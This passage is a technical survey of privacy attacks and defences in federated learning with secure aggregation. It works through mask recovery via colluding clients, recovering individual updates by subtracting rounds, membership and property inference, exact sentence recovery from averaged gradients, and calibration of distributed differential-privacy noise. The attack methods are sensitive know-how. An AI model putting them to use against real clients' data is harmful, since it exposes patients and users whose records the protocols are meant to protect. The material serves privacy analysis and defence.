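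An existing remedy uses anchors, which are made-up records that all the clients know and the server doesn't. Each client masks the anchors along with its data, and the server uses the masked anchors to line up the different coordinate systems. Nosaka and colleagues show that this brings back the original weakness, because a colluding client can give the server the anchors, which then serve as known records for every client's mask. With enough independent anchors, the server recovers all the masks exactly. Adding noise to the private data doesn't prevent this, because the anchors have no noise and the server can still use them to work out the masks.

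They therefore add the noise to the masked anchors, so the server can align the data only approximately and a coalition can only estimate the masks. On two datasets of face photographs, models trained this way were more accurate than models trained on noisy data with a common mask, when both methods kept a low risk of linking reconstructed faces to the right people. These results cover only the attacks they tried, and a better attack could change the comparison.

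### When hospitals could accept a common mask

In fairness, the designers never promised protection against a colluding server. FLAKE, ESCAPED and FedSVD all assume that the server doesn't collude with a client, and Hannemann and colleagues leave that case to future work in the OKRA paper. FLAKE and OKRA also exclude data that an attacker could guess. Ünal and colleagues add that medical institutions have a reputation to lose.

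The argument is strongest for a handful of named hospitals that have signed a contract with an independent operator. It fails if one of the hospitals runs the server, as may well happen in a research consortium. That hospital has both the uploads and the seed, so it can read the others' records without colluding with anyone.

Adding hospitals increases the risk. In the 2017 protocol for sums, the server needs the help of t clients to unmask an update, but here it needs one. If each hospital has a 1 per cent chance of leaking its seed to the server's operator, the chance that at least one does is 5 per cent with five hospitals and 18 per cent with twenty. The leak can also happen years later because, as Nosaka and colleagues point out, the server keeps the uploads and can go back to them. The contract should require the operator to delete the masked data and the Gram matrix after training.

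Excluding guessable data rules out much of what medical records contain, including ages, counts, and yes-or-no answers. Entries like these narrowed infinitely many candidates to two in the example. Finely measured quantities are safer, as long as the server has no similar sample and knows none of the patients' records. A hospital could test its data before joining by running the attacks of Liu and colleagues and Giannella and colleagues on it.

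The hospitals should also check whether they need a common mask. For principal component analysis on different patients with the same features, the server can work from the sum of the hospitals' feature-by-feature tables of products, which ordinary secure aggregation can provide. In the largest such test by Chai and colleagues, with 100,000 features and a million samples, the masked matrix had 100 billion entries. The table of products would have had 10 billion, of which only about 5 billion would need sending because the table is symmetric. With secure aggregation, the server would also have needed help from at least t hospitals to read any one hospital's contribution.

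## Measure what the sum itself reveals

If the protocol works perfectly, with every coalition below the threshold and new masks in each round, a curious server learns only the sum of each round's updates. Anything it can infer from these sums is output leakage, which better masking can't reduce. The amount of leakage depends heavily on how many clients contribute to each sum and how often the same clients participate.

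### Subtracting one round from another

Clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the inputs 4, 9 and 2 in all three rounds. The server learns a sum of 13 from the round with clients 1 and 2, 11 from the round with clients 2 and 3, and 6 from the round with clients 1 and 3. These sums add up to 30 and count every client twice, so the three inputs total 15. The server can then subtract each round's sum from 15 to get the input of the absent client: 15 − 11 = 4 for client 1, 15 − 6 = 9 for client 2, and 15 − 13 = 2 for client 3.

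*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) uses the record of which clients took part in each round to show that a guarantee for one round doesn't extend to many. Each round gives the server one equation, and each client's input is one unknown. The server can make a table with a row for each round and a column for each client, with a 1 where the client took part and a 0 elsewhere. If the rank of this table equals the number of clients, N, the server can solve for every input. The paper proves that when the server picks a fixed fraction of the clients at random each round, N rounds are enough, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as N grows.

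The proof assumes that each client's contribution stays the same from round to round. If the contributions changed completely every time, a round with eight clients would add eight unknowns and only one equation. Real training falls between these cases, and the contributions change little late in training, when the model has nearly settled. An experiment by So and colleagues tested that stage with 40 clients, eight per round, and a small network that reads handwritten digits. The server used the sums from rounds 260 to 300 to estimate each client's local model. The average squared error was 0.17 per cent of the model's squared length, which corresponds to an error of about 4 per cent of its length.

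That figure probably overstates how well the attack works. The server already knows the global model, and late in training every local model is close to it. An error of 4 per cent of the whole model could be larger than the update, which is the part that reveals the client's data.

The number of rounds matters more for hospitals than for phones. Fifty hospitals that train for 300 rounds give the server six times as many equations as it needs. A million phones would need at least a million rounds, and most phones take part in only a few.

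A group of hospitals can check its own schedule, because the table records only who took part in each round. If all five hospitals join every round, every row is the same and the server learns only the total. If hospital E misses a round, the server can estimate E's contribution by subtraction, as in the earlier example. The check should also cover combinations in which one client's input dominates. A server that can compute 100 times client 1's input plus client 2's input has nearly recovered client 1's input.

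### Keeping the same clients together

As a defence, So and colleagues propose dividing the clients into fixed batches whose members always take part together or not at all. With eight clients in batches of two and four clients per round, the server can choose any two of the four batches, which allows six cohorts. The server cannot separate the two members of a batch, however it combines the sums. They also prove that any selection rule that meets their definition of privacy over many rounds must have this structure, as long as each round includes at most half the clients.

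Batches make it harder to fill a round, because a batch is available only if all its members are. The server has to skip a round when too few complete batches are online. The next table is for 120 clients with 12 per round. The share of skipped rounds comes from their formula, assuming each client is offline 30 per cent of the time. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with the images spread evenly among the clients and offline rates from 10 to 50 per cent.

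| Clients per batch | Possible cohorts | Rounds skipped | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | About 10¹⁶ | Almost none | 64.6% |
| 3 | 91,390 | Under 0.1% | 64.8% |
| 4 | 4,060 | 1.4% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 190 | 30% | 65.0% |
| 12 (fixed groups) | 10 | 87% | 55.7% |

Batches of three or four therefore had almost no drawback in this experiment. But small batches offer little protection against collusion. If 20 per cent of clients collude with the server, a client has a 1 in 25 chance that both others in its batch of three collude. For a batch of six, the chance that all five others collude is about 1 in 3,000.

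The protocol must also enforce the batches. If a member drops out after the server selects its batch, ordinary dropout recovery produces a sum without that member's update, and comparing this sum with another round's exposes the missing update. To prevent this, the remaining clients would have to refuse to unmask the sum.

### How many bits a sum gives away

Even a single sum reveals something about each client's update, and mutual information measures how much, in bits. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, derived an upper limit for one round in which each of N clients takes a single training step on a batch of B examples:

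C d\* / ((N − 1) B) + (d\*/2) log(N / (N − 1)).

Here d\* is the number of independent directions in which the gradient varies, which can be much smaller than the number of entries, and C is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. The first term shrinks with larger batches because the distribution of an average over many examples gets closer to a bell curve. The second term is the leakage that remains if the updates follow a bell curve exactly, and larger batches don't reduce it.

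With two clients, the second term is half a bit per direction. With 20 it is 0.037 bits, and with 100 it is 0.007, so the leakage is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clients. Dropouts and colluders don't count towards N. If 20 of 100 clients drop out and 50 others collude with the server, 30 honest clients remain, and the second term is more than three times as large as with all 100.

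The result assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which isn't true of hospitals with different patients. It also excludes networks with some of the most common components, such as ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs. Over many rounds of training, the limit on what leaks about a client grows with the number of rounds that client joins. That limit doesn't account for the subtraction attack, in which the rounds without client 1 helped to expose client 1, because the derivation assumes that the other clients' gradients are fresh random draws each round.

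Elkordy and colleagues then measured the leakage with a small neural network trained to detect the dependence between one client's update and the sum. They split the MNIST handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs among 50 clients and summed the updates of between 2 and 50 of them. When the sum included more than 20 clients, each round leaked less than 5 per cent of the information in a client's batch for the photographs and less than 2 per cent for the digits.

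These percentages sound small because a batch holds a lot of information. The same method puts a single photograph at 1,403 bits and a digit at 567, which allows a conversion:

| Training | What the client used | Reported leakage per round | In bits | In images' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, photographs | 32 images | Under 5% | Under 2,245 | 1.6 |
| One step, digits | 32 images | Under 2% | Under 363 | 0.6 |
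| Full pass, photographs | 1,000 images | Under 0.1% | Under 1,403 | 1.0 |
| Full pass, digits | 1,200 images | Under 0.1% | Under 680 | 1.2 |

The leaked bits may describe only what the images in the batch have in common. But these figures don't rule out a leak the size of one image. The real leakage could also be higher, since the estimate includes only the dependence that the measuring network learns.

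The effect of batch size needs the same care, because leakage is given as a share of the information in the batch. With 20 clients, the leakage for photographs fell from about 12 per cent to under 1 per cent as the batch grew from 16 images to 256. The larger batch contains 16 times as much information, so the percentage would fall from 12 to 0.75 even if the number of leaked bits stayed the same.

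In the tests, leakage grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so training in fewer rounds helps protect clients' data. Taking one step per round leaked less per round than making a full pass over the data, but training took more rounds. By the time a simple model classified 85 per cent of the digits correctly, the single-step method had leaked 0.11 per cent of a client's dataset and the full-pass method 0.058 per cent.

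### Was this record in the data?

In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. The answer is only one bit, but it can reveal the patient's diagnosis if everyone in the dataset has the same disease. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, lists a paper by Ngo, Östman and colleagues whose title is its conclusion, *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*.

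A small calculation shows why the other clients' updates may not hide whether client 1's data includes a particular record. Suppose the server can compute client 1's update with and without the record, and the two versions differ by 0.1 in every entry. A hundred other clients add updates whose entries vary independently around a known average with a standard deviation of 1. In any one entry, their combined noise has a standard deviation of 10, a hundred times the difference the server is looking for.

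But the server can add up all the entries. With a million of them, the difference grows to 100,000, while the noise grows only to 10 × √1,000,000 = 10,000. The two versions are then ten standard deviations apart, and a server that picks the nearer one is wrong about 3 times in 10 million. With 10,000 entries, they are one standard deviation apart, and the server is wrong 31 per cent of the time. To get that much protection with a million entries, the client would need 10,000 others in the sum instead of 100.

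Real updates are less favourable to the attacker. Their entries are correlated, so the relevant dimension is closer to d\* than to the length of the update, and randomness in local training makes the two versions hard to predict exactly.

In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) look for patterns of gene activity that run across several types of immune cell. They use data from 261 blood donors, 162 of them with lupus, and release the ten strongest patterns. Their attack measures how well a donor's record fits these patterns, because patterns computed from a group tend to fit its members slightly better than outsiders.

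The attack's AUC is the chance that it gives a random member a higher score than a random outsider, so 0.5 is pure guessing. When the coordinator could see each site's own patterns, the AUC was 0.906. When it saw only the merged patterns, as secure aggregation is meant to ensure, the AUC was 0.609. The benefit depended on site size. Without secure aggregation, the AUC was 0.61 against sites with 130 donors each and 0.98 against sites with 20.

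The 0.609 comes from a simulation that didn't run a real protocol, and ordinary secure aggregation wouldn't fit the method as described, because the coordinator merges the sites' summaries by stacking them and so sees each one in full. To get the same result from a sum, each site would have to send the products of all pairs of entries in its patterns, about 136 million numbers instead of 165,000. The coordinator would then see the summed table, which contains more than the ten patterns that Faes and colleagues tested.

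The released patterns reveal more than membership. A classifier that used each donor's scores on them could predict the donor's ancestry with an AUC of 0.81 and sex with an AUC of 0.65. An attacker would need the donor's gene activity to compute those scores, but no other data about the donor. Hiding the sites' contributions doesn't prevent this, because the link between ancestry and the immune patterns is in the result.

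### Linking a property to a client

A membership test on one sum can suggest that some client in the round had the record, and repeated rounds can show which client. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) combines the two ideas in an attack called PROLIN. The server follows the protocol and needs only the sums, the list of participants in each round, and some data similar to the clients' data.

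In each round, the server uses its own data to compute example updates, some with the target record and some without, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier multiplies each entry of an update by a weight and adds the results to get a single score.

Because scoring is only multiplication and addition, the score of a sum equals the sum of the scores. With weights of 2 and −1, an update of (3, 1) scores 5 and an update of (1, 4) scores −2. Their sum, (4, 5), scores 3, which is 5 − 2. The server can therefore score each round's sum and solve for the individual clients' scores, just as it solved for 4, 9 and 2. An earlier method reconstructed every client's entire average update before classifying it, so small errors in tens of thousands of entries could add up.

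Kerkouche and colleagues tested this with 50 clients, ten per round, over 300 rounds. Five of the clients had the target image in their training data. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine two shares: how many of the clients the attack names had the image, and how many of the clients with the image it names. Naming four of the five and one other client would give 0.8, and naming all 50 would give 0.18.

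In one membership test, PROLIN's score reached 0.79 by round 120. The earlier method scored 0.83 at round 20, but its score then dropped quickly, and a real attacker wouldn't know when to stop. In another test, PROLIN reached 0.86. The attack worked best on clients with little data, because each image has more influence on an update computed from few images.

The same method can detect clients that sabotage training by reversing their updates or by training the model to make more mistakes. This helps an honest server, but it also shows that the sums don't hide individual behaviour.

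More clients make the attack harder. For one kind of sabotage, the earlier method's score fell from 1.0 with 50 clients to 0.69 with 100 and 0.21 with 200, while PROLIN's fell less. PROLIN needs about two rounds per client to settle, so with 200 clients it would need about 400 rounds. The attack also relies on clients keeping the same data and training on all of it in every round they join.

### Entries that only one client changes

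A sum of many updates can still reveal one client's data. In the keyboard model with an entry for each word, if only one phone in the round typed a rare surname, the sum for that surname is that phone's value. The division attack on images also works on a sum when exactly one training example in the whole round activates a unit. Larger cohorts make this kind of exposure rarer for common features but do little for unusual ones. A server that alters the model can cause it deliberately.

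*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes releasing an entry of the sum only if at least t clients contributed a non-zero value to it. It builds on Flamingo, in which a small committee of decryptors removes the masks.

Each client adds an extra mask to its non-zero entries only and shares that mask with the decryptors. It also sends a list of those entries' positions. Suppose there are two clients and one decryptor, t is 2, and the arithmetic is modulo 100. Only client 1 has a non-zero first entry, and both clients have a non-zero second entry.

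| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1's value and extra mask | 5 + 37 | 2 + 18 |
| Client 2's value and extra mask | 0, no mask | 4 + 60 |
| Sum after the usual masks are gone | 42 | 84 |
| What the decryptor returns | Nothing | 78 |
| What the server learns | Nothing | 6 |

A server that lied about the lists to get more masks would gain nothing, because the masks it received wouldn't match those in the sum. With several decryptors, each client adds a mask for each of them, so one honest decryptor can keep an entry hidden by withholding its mask. Colluding clients can claim to have contributed, so the threshold has to be the maximum number of colluders plus t. With 100 clients, up to 20 colluders and t = 5, the decryptors should require 25 contributors.

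To hide the values, the defence shows the server and the decryptors the positions of each named client's non-zero entries. In the keyboard model, those positions again give away the words each person typed. Suimon and colleagues argue that the positions pose little threat of reconstruction, but acknowledge that an attacker could infer sensitive properties from them, a problem they leave to future work.

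To save effort, the method protects only certain layers, which make up between 5 and 40 per cent of the update depending on the model. This makes sense for layers where the positions reveal little and the values reveal a lot, as with images, but it would be a poor choice for a word embedding table.

### Reading sentences from an average

Until recently, attacks that recovered exact text needed a single client's gradient. The strongest, DAGER, could recover up to 128 sentences, but it failed once the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) approached the model's width, the length of the vectors it uses internally. A sum over many clients contains far more tokens than a typical batch. *TIGER (2026)*, another attack on this type of language model, also assumes an honest-but-curious server that studies the updates it observes.

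Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recover whole sentences from the average in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*. The attacker is a client that follows the protocol and never sees a message meant for the server. The attack has five steps.

1. The client compares the model before and after the round to get the average gradient, then removes its own contribution.
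2. It looks for non-zero rows in the model's input table, which has one row per token. These show which tokens the others used.
3. It builds candidate sentences one token at a time. The gradient of the output layer contains traces of the text that came before each token, and the client prefers continuations that match these traces and read naturally.
4. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether the average contains it, at a consistent strength, for at least three of the candidate's tokens.
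5. It subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has confirmed and starts again on the remainder.

In the main test, four other clients each trained on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens, so the average covered up to 2,048 tokens. The model had a width of 768. The attack found 866 of the 921 distinct tokens and no false ones. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100 of 128, all of them correct.

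How much the attack recovers depends on the number of sentences in the average, whichever clients they come from. With 512 sentences of up to eight tokens, it recovered 43 per cent when they came from 64 clients and 41 per cent when they came from four. Recovery falls towards zero as the number of tokens grows much larger than the model's width. The attack also does worse on long sentences. In tests on emails, it recovered every sentence at lengths of 16 to 48 tokens. At 96 tokens it recovered far fewer, and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong.

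The full attack works only on models that run the two main parts of each layer in parallel, such as Pythia and GPT-J. On GPT-2, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all tests, 38 of them exact, and found nothing with eight clients of 64 sentences each. GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output, which makes it harder to tell which tokens the clients used. Shrikanth and colleagues note that small models for phones usually share a table too, so the attack threatens them less than it threatens a group of companies fine-tuning a larger model.

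Limiting the size of the gradients, a common precaution, made no difference to the attack. The attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, an update rule that rescales each entry, but an attack designed for that rule might succeed. Adding random noise to the gradients also stopped the attack at every noise level tested.

A curious server receives the same average, so it could run the attack too. The attack does not show who wrote each recovered sentence, but a sentence may identify its author, and the server could look for the author by comparing rounds.

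The table lists what each attack needs. The cohort is the number of clients whose contributions are in one sum.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Cohort tested | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier exact text recovery (DAGER) | A single client's gradient | 1 | Fewer tokens than the model's width |
| Disaggregation, So and colleagues | Sums from 40 rounds | 8 of 40 clients | Contributions barely change |
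| Membership and sabotage, Kerkouche and colleagues | Sums from up to 300 rounds | 10 of 50 clients in the main tests | Clients keep the same data, and the server has similar data |
| Membership, Faes and colleagues | One merged result | Sites that share 261 donors | The attacker has the donor's record |
| Exact text recovery, Shrikanth and colleagues | One average | 4 to 64 other clients in the tests above | Short sentences and a suitable model |

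## Add noise so that the sum can be released

Random noise stopped the sentence-recovery attack of Shrikanth and colleagues at every noise level they tested, but a better attack might still have worked. Differential privacy is a way to choose the noise so that a stated limit on leakage holds against every attack, whatever the attacker already knows.

### What epsilon and delta mean

Suppose a server publishes that five hospitals treated 100 patients in total. An attacker knows 99 of them and suspects that Dana is the last. The exact total confirms this, because without Dana it would be 99.

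Suppose the server adds a random whole number to the sum before publishing it: 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at each step. If the server publishes 101, that result had a probability of 1/6 with Dana in the data and 1/12 without, so the attacker's odds that Dana was a patient double. No published number can change those odds by more than a factor of 2 in either direction, so an attacker who started at 50 per cent ends up between 33 and 67 per cent.

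Differential privacy generalises this. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In the example e^ε is 2, so ε is 0.69, and δ is 0. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1 the odds can change by a factor of 2.7. At ε = 10 the factor is 22,000, enough to raise an attacker's confidence from 50 per cent to 99.995 per cent. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) includes a table of earlier studies with values of ε from 0.01 to 1,000.

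δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. A method that published one patient's record, picked at random from 100,000, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100,000, even though it exposed somebody every time. So δ should be far below one divided by the number of people. With secure aggregation δ can't be zero, because someone might break the cryptography, but *SoK* gives a negligible 2⁻¹²⁸ as the typical amount this adds to δ.

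The guarantee also depends on how much data the noise is meant to hide. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 2 is enough to hide one patient's contribution. Hiding a hospital's whole count, which could be from 0 to 1,000, would take about a thousand times as much noise, which would far exceed the total of 100. Systems for phones usually protect all the data on one phone, which is feasible when many phones contribute and each has little influence.

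For model updates the usual choice is Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve. Its strength depends on r, the largest change one client can make to the sum divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, use the bound

ε ≤ r²/2 + r √(2 ln(1/δ)).

With r = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is at most 5.3. If a client contributes to T sums, r grows by a factor of √T.

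### Who adds the noise

If 100 clients want a sum with noise of standard deviation 10, each can add independent noise of standard deviation 1. The variance of independent noise, which is the square of its standard deviation, adds across clients, so the total variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10.

| Who adds the noise | Each client's noise | Noise in the sum | Whom a client has to trust |
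|---|---|---|---|
| The server, after summing (central) | None | 10 | The server, which sees the exact sum and must really add the noise |
| Each client, enough for itself (local) | 10 | 100 | Nobody |
| Each client, a small part (distributed) | 1 | 10 | The aggregation protocol, and enough other clients |

Local noise reduces accuracy by a factor of √n. The loss can be severe even at a large scale. According to *SoK*, a Google system that collected usage statistics with local noise failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

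Distributed noise gives the accuracy of the central method without showing the server an exact sum. Each client adds too little noise to protect itself, so its privacy also depends on the masking. Wei and colleagues have clients add noise and then split the result into shares for several servers, and report substantially higher accuracy than with local noise alone. Splitting doesn't change the total, so the gain presumably comes from clients adding less noise than they would need on their own. In that case, the noise would protect them poorly if all the servers pooled their shares.

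### Noise in whole numbers

Masks work on whole numbers modulo R, so the noise must also be in whole numbers. Rounding Gaussian noise can fail. If 100 clients each draw noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and round it to the nearest whole number, the total noise is meant to have a standard deviation of 1. But a client's noise is more than 0.5 from zero only about 6 times in 10 million, so it nearly always rounds to 0 and the released sum is almost always exact. Even with larger noise, the usual privacy proof for Gaussian noise doesn't apply, because a sum of rounded numbers is not the same as a rounded sum.

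The discrete Gaussian avoids this by drawing each whole number k with probability proportional to exp(−k²/2s²). With s = 1, a client draws 0 about 40 per cent of the time, +1 and −1 about 24 per cent each, and +2 and −2 about 5 per cent each. Sums of such draws don't follow a discrete Gaussian exactly, but Kairouz and colleagues prove that they come very close unless each client's noise is small. By their formula, with 100 clients and a million entries, the mismatch adds about 0.5 to r if each client's noise has a standard deviation of one step, and less than a trillionth if the standard deviation is two steps.

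Skellam noise has no mismatch, because sums of Skellam draws are again Skellam. If n clients each add noise of variance μ/n, the total has variance exactly μ. A Skellam draw is the difference between two draws from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events such as calls arriving in an hour. If a client draws 3 and 5, its noise is −2. *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) points out that common software already includes a Poisson sampler, whereas a home-made discrete Gaussian sampler can have errors that destroy the privacy. For Skellam noise of variance μ, each of the two Poisson draws needs a mean of μ/2. One sentence in the paper gives the mean as μ, which would double the variance.

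### From an update to a noisy upload

Both schemes prepare an update in the same way. In the example below, two clients each have an update with two entries, the clipping limit is 5, the step size is 0.5, and the modulus is 100.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Update | (8, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Clip to length 5 | (5, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Divide by the step | (10, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Flatten | (7.07, 7.07) | (4.24, −4.24) |
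| Round at random | (7, 7) | (4, −4) |
| Add whole-number noise | (5, 8) | (5, −5) |
| Reduce modulo 100 | (5, 8) | (5, 95) |

Client 1's entries lie between 0 and 99, so reducing modulo 100 leaves them at (5, 8), while client 2's −5 becomes 95. The clients then add their usual masks, and the server learns only the sum modulo 100, (10, 3). The server undoes the flattening and multiplies by the step size to get (4.60, 2.47). The exact sum of the clipped updates is (5, 3).

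Clipping limits how far one client can move the sum, which determines how much noise the sum needs. It also distorts large updates, as it did with the 8. Flattening spreads a large entry across all the entries without changing the vector's Euclidean length. In this example, it replaces two entries a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Real schemes first flip some signs at random.

Rounding can make a vector longer, so clients repeat the rounding until the length is within an agreed bound. For a vector with a million entries, rounding can add about 250,000 to the squared length, with length measured in rounding steps. If the clipping limit were 10 steps, the length could grow from 10 to about 500, and the noise would also have to grow fiftyfold. With a limit of 5,000 steps, the length grows by only 0.5 per cent.

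The step also determines how large the modulus must be. With 100 clients, a limit of 5,000 steps and r = 1, each entry of the sum has a standard deviation of about 5,000 steps. A 16-bit modulus leaves room for about 6.5 standard deviations on either side of zero. A 15-bit modulus leaves room for only 3.2, and roughly 1,200 of the million entries would wrap around. Wrapping reduces accuracy but not privacy, because the sum already contains the noise when it wraps.

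### Noise that colluders can subtract

Colluding clients know their own noise and can subtract it from the sum. If n clients each add variance σ²/n and c of them collude with the server, only (n − c)/n of the planned variance still protects the others. Clients that drop out before uploading never add their noise, so d dropouts reduce the fraction to (n − c − d)/n. The table shows the effect for 100 clients who planned for r = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

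| Situation | Variance left | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion or dropouts | 100% | 5.3 |
| 30 collude | 70% | 6.4 |
| 30 collude, 20 others drop out | 50% | 7.8 |
| 99 collude | 1% | 98 |

The remedy is for each client to add noise with variance σ²/(n − c − d), where c is the number of colluders and d the number of dropouts to allow for. With n = 100, c = 30 and d = 20, that is σ²/50, twice the naive amount. If nobody colludes or drops out, the noise in the sum has twice the variance needed, so its standard deviation is 41 per cent too high. Planning for 99 colluders and no dropouts would mean that every client adds the full σ², as in the local method.

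The secret-sharing threshold t can enforce the assumption about dropouts, since it guarantees that every sum includes inputs from at least t − c honest clients, where c is the number of colluders. With t = 80 and c = 30, every sum contains noise from at least 50 honest clients. In general, each client should add noise with variance σ²/(t − c).

An earlier proposal had all clients generate the same noise from a shared seed, which would avoid the mismatch between discrete Gaussians. Kairouz and colleagues point out that a single curious client could then remove all the noise. *SoK* describes two alternatives. One party that never sees the result could draw the noise, or several servers could draw it jointly under encryption. Colluding clients then have no noise to subtract, but the clients have to trust the extra party in the first case, and the servers have to do slower computations in the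 second.

### What accuracy remains

With enough bits per entry, models trained with distributed noise are almost as accurate as models trained with central noise. Kairouz and colleagues trained a model with about a million parameters to recognise handwriting from 3,400 writers, using 100 writers in each of 1,500 rounds, and trained two models on Stack Overflow questions and answers. With 16 bits or fewer per entry, they nearly matched the accuracy of central Gaussian noise. Agarwal and colleagues got the same result with Skellam noise on handwriting, Shakespeare's plays and Stack Overflow.

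Even when a method matches the accuracy of the central method, the noise still reduces accuracy. In a test that predicted the next word with 1,000 clients per round, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 times the clipping limit gave an ε of about 10, and 0.3 times gave 234. To keep accuracy near a target of 25.2 per cent, Kairouz and colleagues used only 0.07 times the limit, which is far too little noise for a useful privacy guarantee.

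Those values of ε also don't apply to the server. They assume that the attacker doesn't know which clients took part in each round, but the server does, and this assumption lowers ε considerably. The average writer in the handwriting test took part in 44 rounds. If r were 1 in each of them, the overall r would be 6.6, and the limit on ε would be about 54.

Daly and colleagues report that the distributed noise in Google's text selection models for Android was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so they tested the models for memorised data instead. Google added the noise on the server for more than thirty Gboard language models, which it launched with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These figures assume that the server adds the noise honestly. The highest ε allows the odds to change by a factor of about 880,000.

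Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) write in *Confidential Federated Computations* that the best central methods are hard to distribute because they need either a secret random choice of clients or noise that depends on earlier rounds. They propose having secure hardware add the noise in a way clients can verify.

### When the server sees the exact sum first

The synthetic-image system of Hoefler and colleagues uses the central method, in which the server adds noise to exact sums. Each client uses a public model to convert its images to short vectors, then clips and sums them. The server generates artificial images from the noisy sums and trains a classifier on them. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classifier reached about 81 per cent accuracy on satellite photographs, 75 per cent on blood cells, and 29 per cent on photographs in 100 categories. On photographs in ten categories, it reached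 62 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without noise and 25 per cent at ε = 1.

Vector length strongly affected accuracy because every entry needs noise. On the satellite photographs, shortening the vectors from 512 entries to 128 at the same image resolution raised accuracy from 59 to 78 per cent.

The guarantee protects only the content of a single image. The server releases the number of images in each category without noise, and that number was what the five hospitals needed to keep secret. The paper's introduction describes clients protecting their statistics before sending them, but in the algorithm the server adds the noise. A membership test scored an AUC of 0.501, no better than guessing, but it was run on what the server releases, not on the exact sums the server holds.

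Hoefler and colleagues could close this gap with little extra work, since their clients already clip their data and use secure aggregation. If each of the 20 clients added whole-number noise with a twentieth of the variance, the server would receive sums that were already noisy, with nearly the same accuracy. To allow for five colluders, each client would add a fifteenth of the variance, which would raise the standard deviation of the total noise by 15 per cent.

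## Check whether the semi-honest assumption fits

Most of the proofs in the earlier sections assume a semi-honest server. Whether a real server will behave that way depends on who controls it and what would happen if they cheated.

How well the semi-honest assumption fits can differ greatly between projects. For example, six hospitals might train a model on patient records, with a university computing centre running the server, while a phone maker might train a keyboard model on the phones of millions of customers.

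### Five questions about the parties

The most important question is who runs the server. If one of the six hospitals runs it, the server already colludes with a client, so every calculation has to include at least one colluder. An outside computing centre avoids this. In a company, the assumption holds only as long as an attacker can't change the code, which may be weak protection. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that two or three employees are generally enough to approve a change to a company's code. A few colluding employees could therefore turn a semi-honest server into a malicious one.

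Whoever writes the client software must also be trusted, because they can defeat any protocol with an update that sends the data unmasked. Boenisch and colleagues note that on phones this software is usually proprietary and hard for users to inspect, and that its developer is usually the company that runs the server. In that case, masking protects users only from people who can access the server but can't change the phones' software updates. Hospitals can instead choose an open-source client, compile it themselves, and have their own staff read the messages it sends.

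Clients also need to know who else is in the round. Six hospitals can exchange public keys at a meeting, since each has only five to check. Phones can't authenticate each other without help, so they depend on a registry, and the phone maker is the obvious candidate to run it.

A breach or a court order can expose whatever the server has stored. Without secure aggregation, that may include every client's update from every round. With it, the records contain only the semi-honest server's view, which is masked updates, encrypted shares, and the totals. They reveal no individual update unless somebody also obtains enough clients' shares, which clients can prevent by deleting their keys and shares after each round. A court order to change the software for one customer would make the server malicious, so the semi-honest guarantee would no longer apply. Whether a court can issue such an order depends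 on the country.

Finally, contracts can bind the parties, but they deter only cheating that somebody might notice. Boenisch and colleagues consider a server that cheats in a few rounds and trains honestly in the others, so that the finished model works as expected. A contract with the computing centre should therefore give the hospitals the right to inspect the centre's code and logs.

| Question | Six hospitals | Phone maker |
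|---|---|---|
| Who runs the server? | An outside computing centre | The phone maker |
| Who writes the client software? | An open-source project, and the hospitals can check it | The phone maker |
| Can clients verify each other? | Yes, by exchanging keys in person | Only through a registry |
| What do stored records expose? | Totals over at most six hospitals | Totals over hundreds or thousands of phones |
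| What binds the parties? | A contract that all seven negotiate | Terms that the phone maker wrote, and the law |

The semi-honest assumption is reasonable for the hospitals. For the phone maker, it fits a thief who copies the logs, but it doesn't fit the company itself, which controls the server, the software and probably the registry.

### Lying about dropouts

One way a malicious server can get around secure aggregation is to give clients conflicting lists of dropouts. To prevent this, clients sign the list in the version of the protocol for malicious parties.

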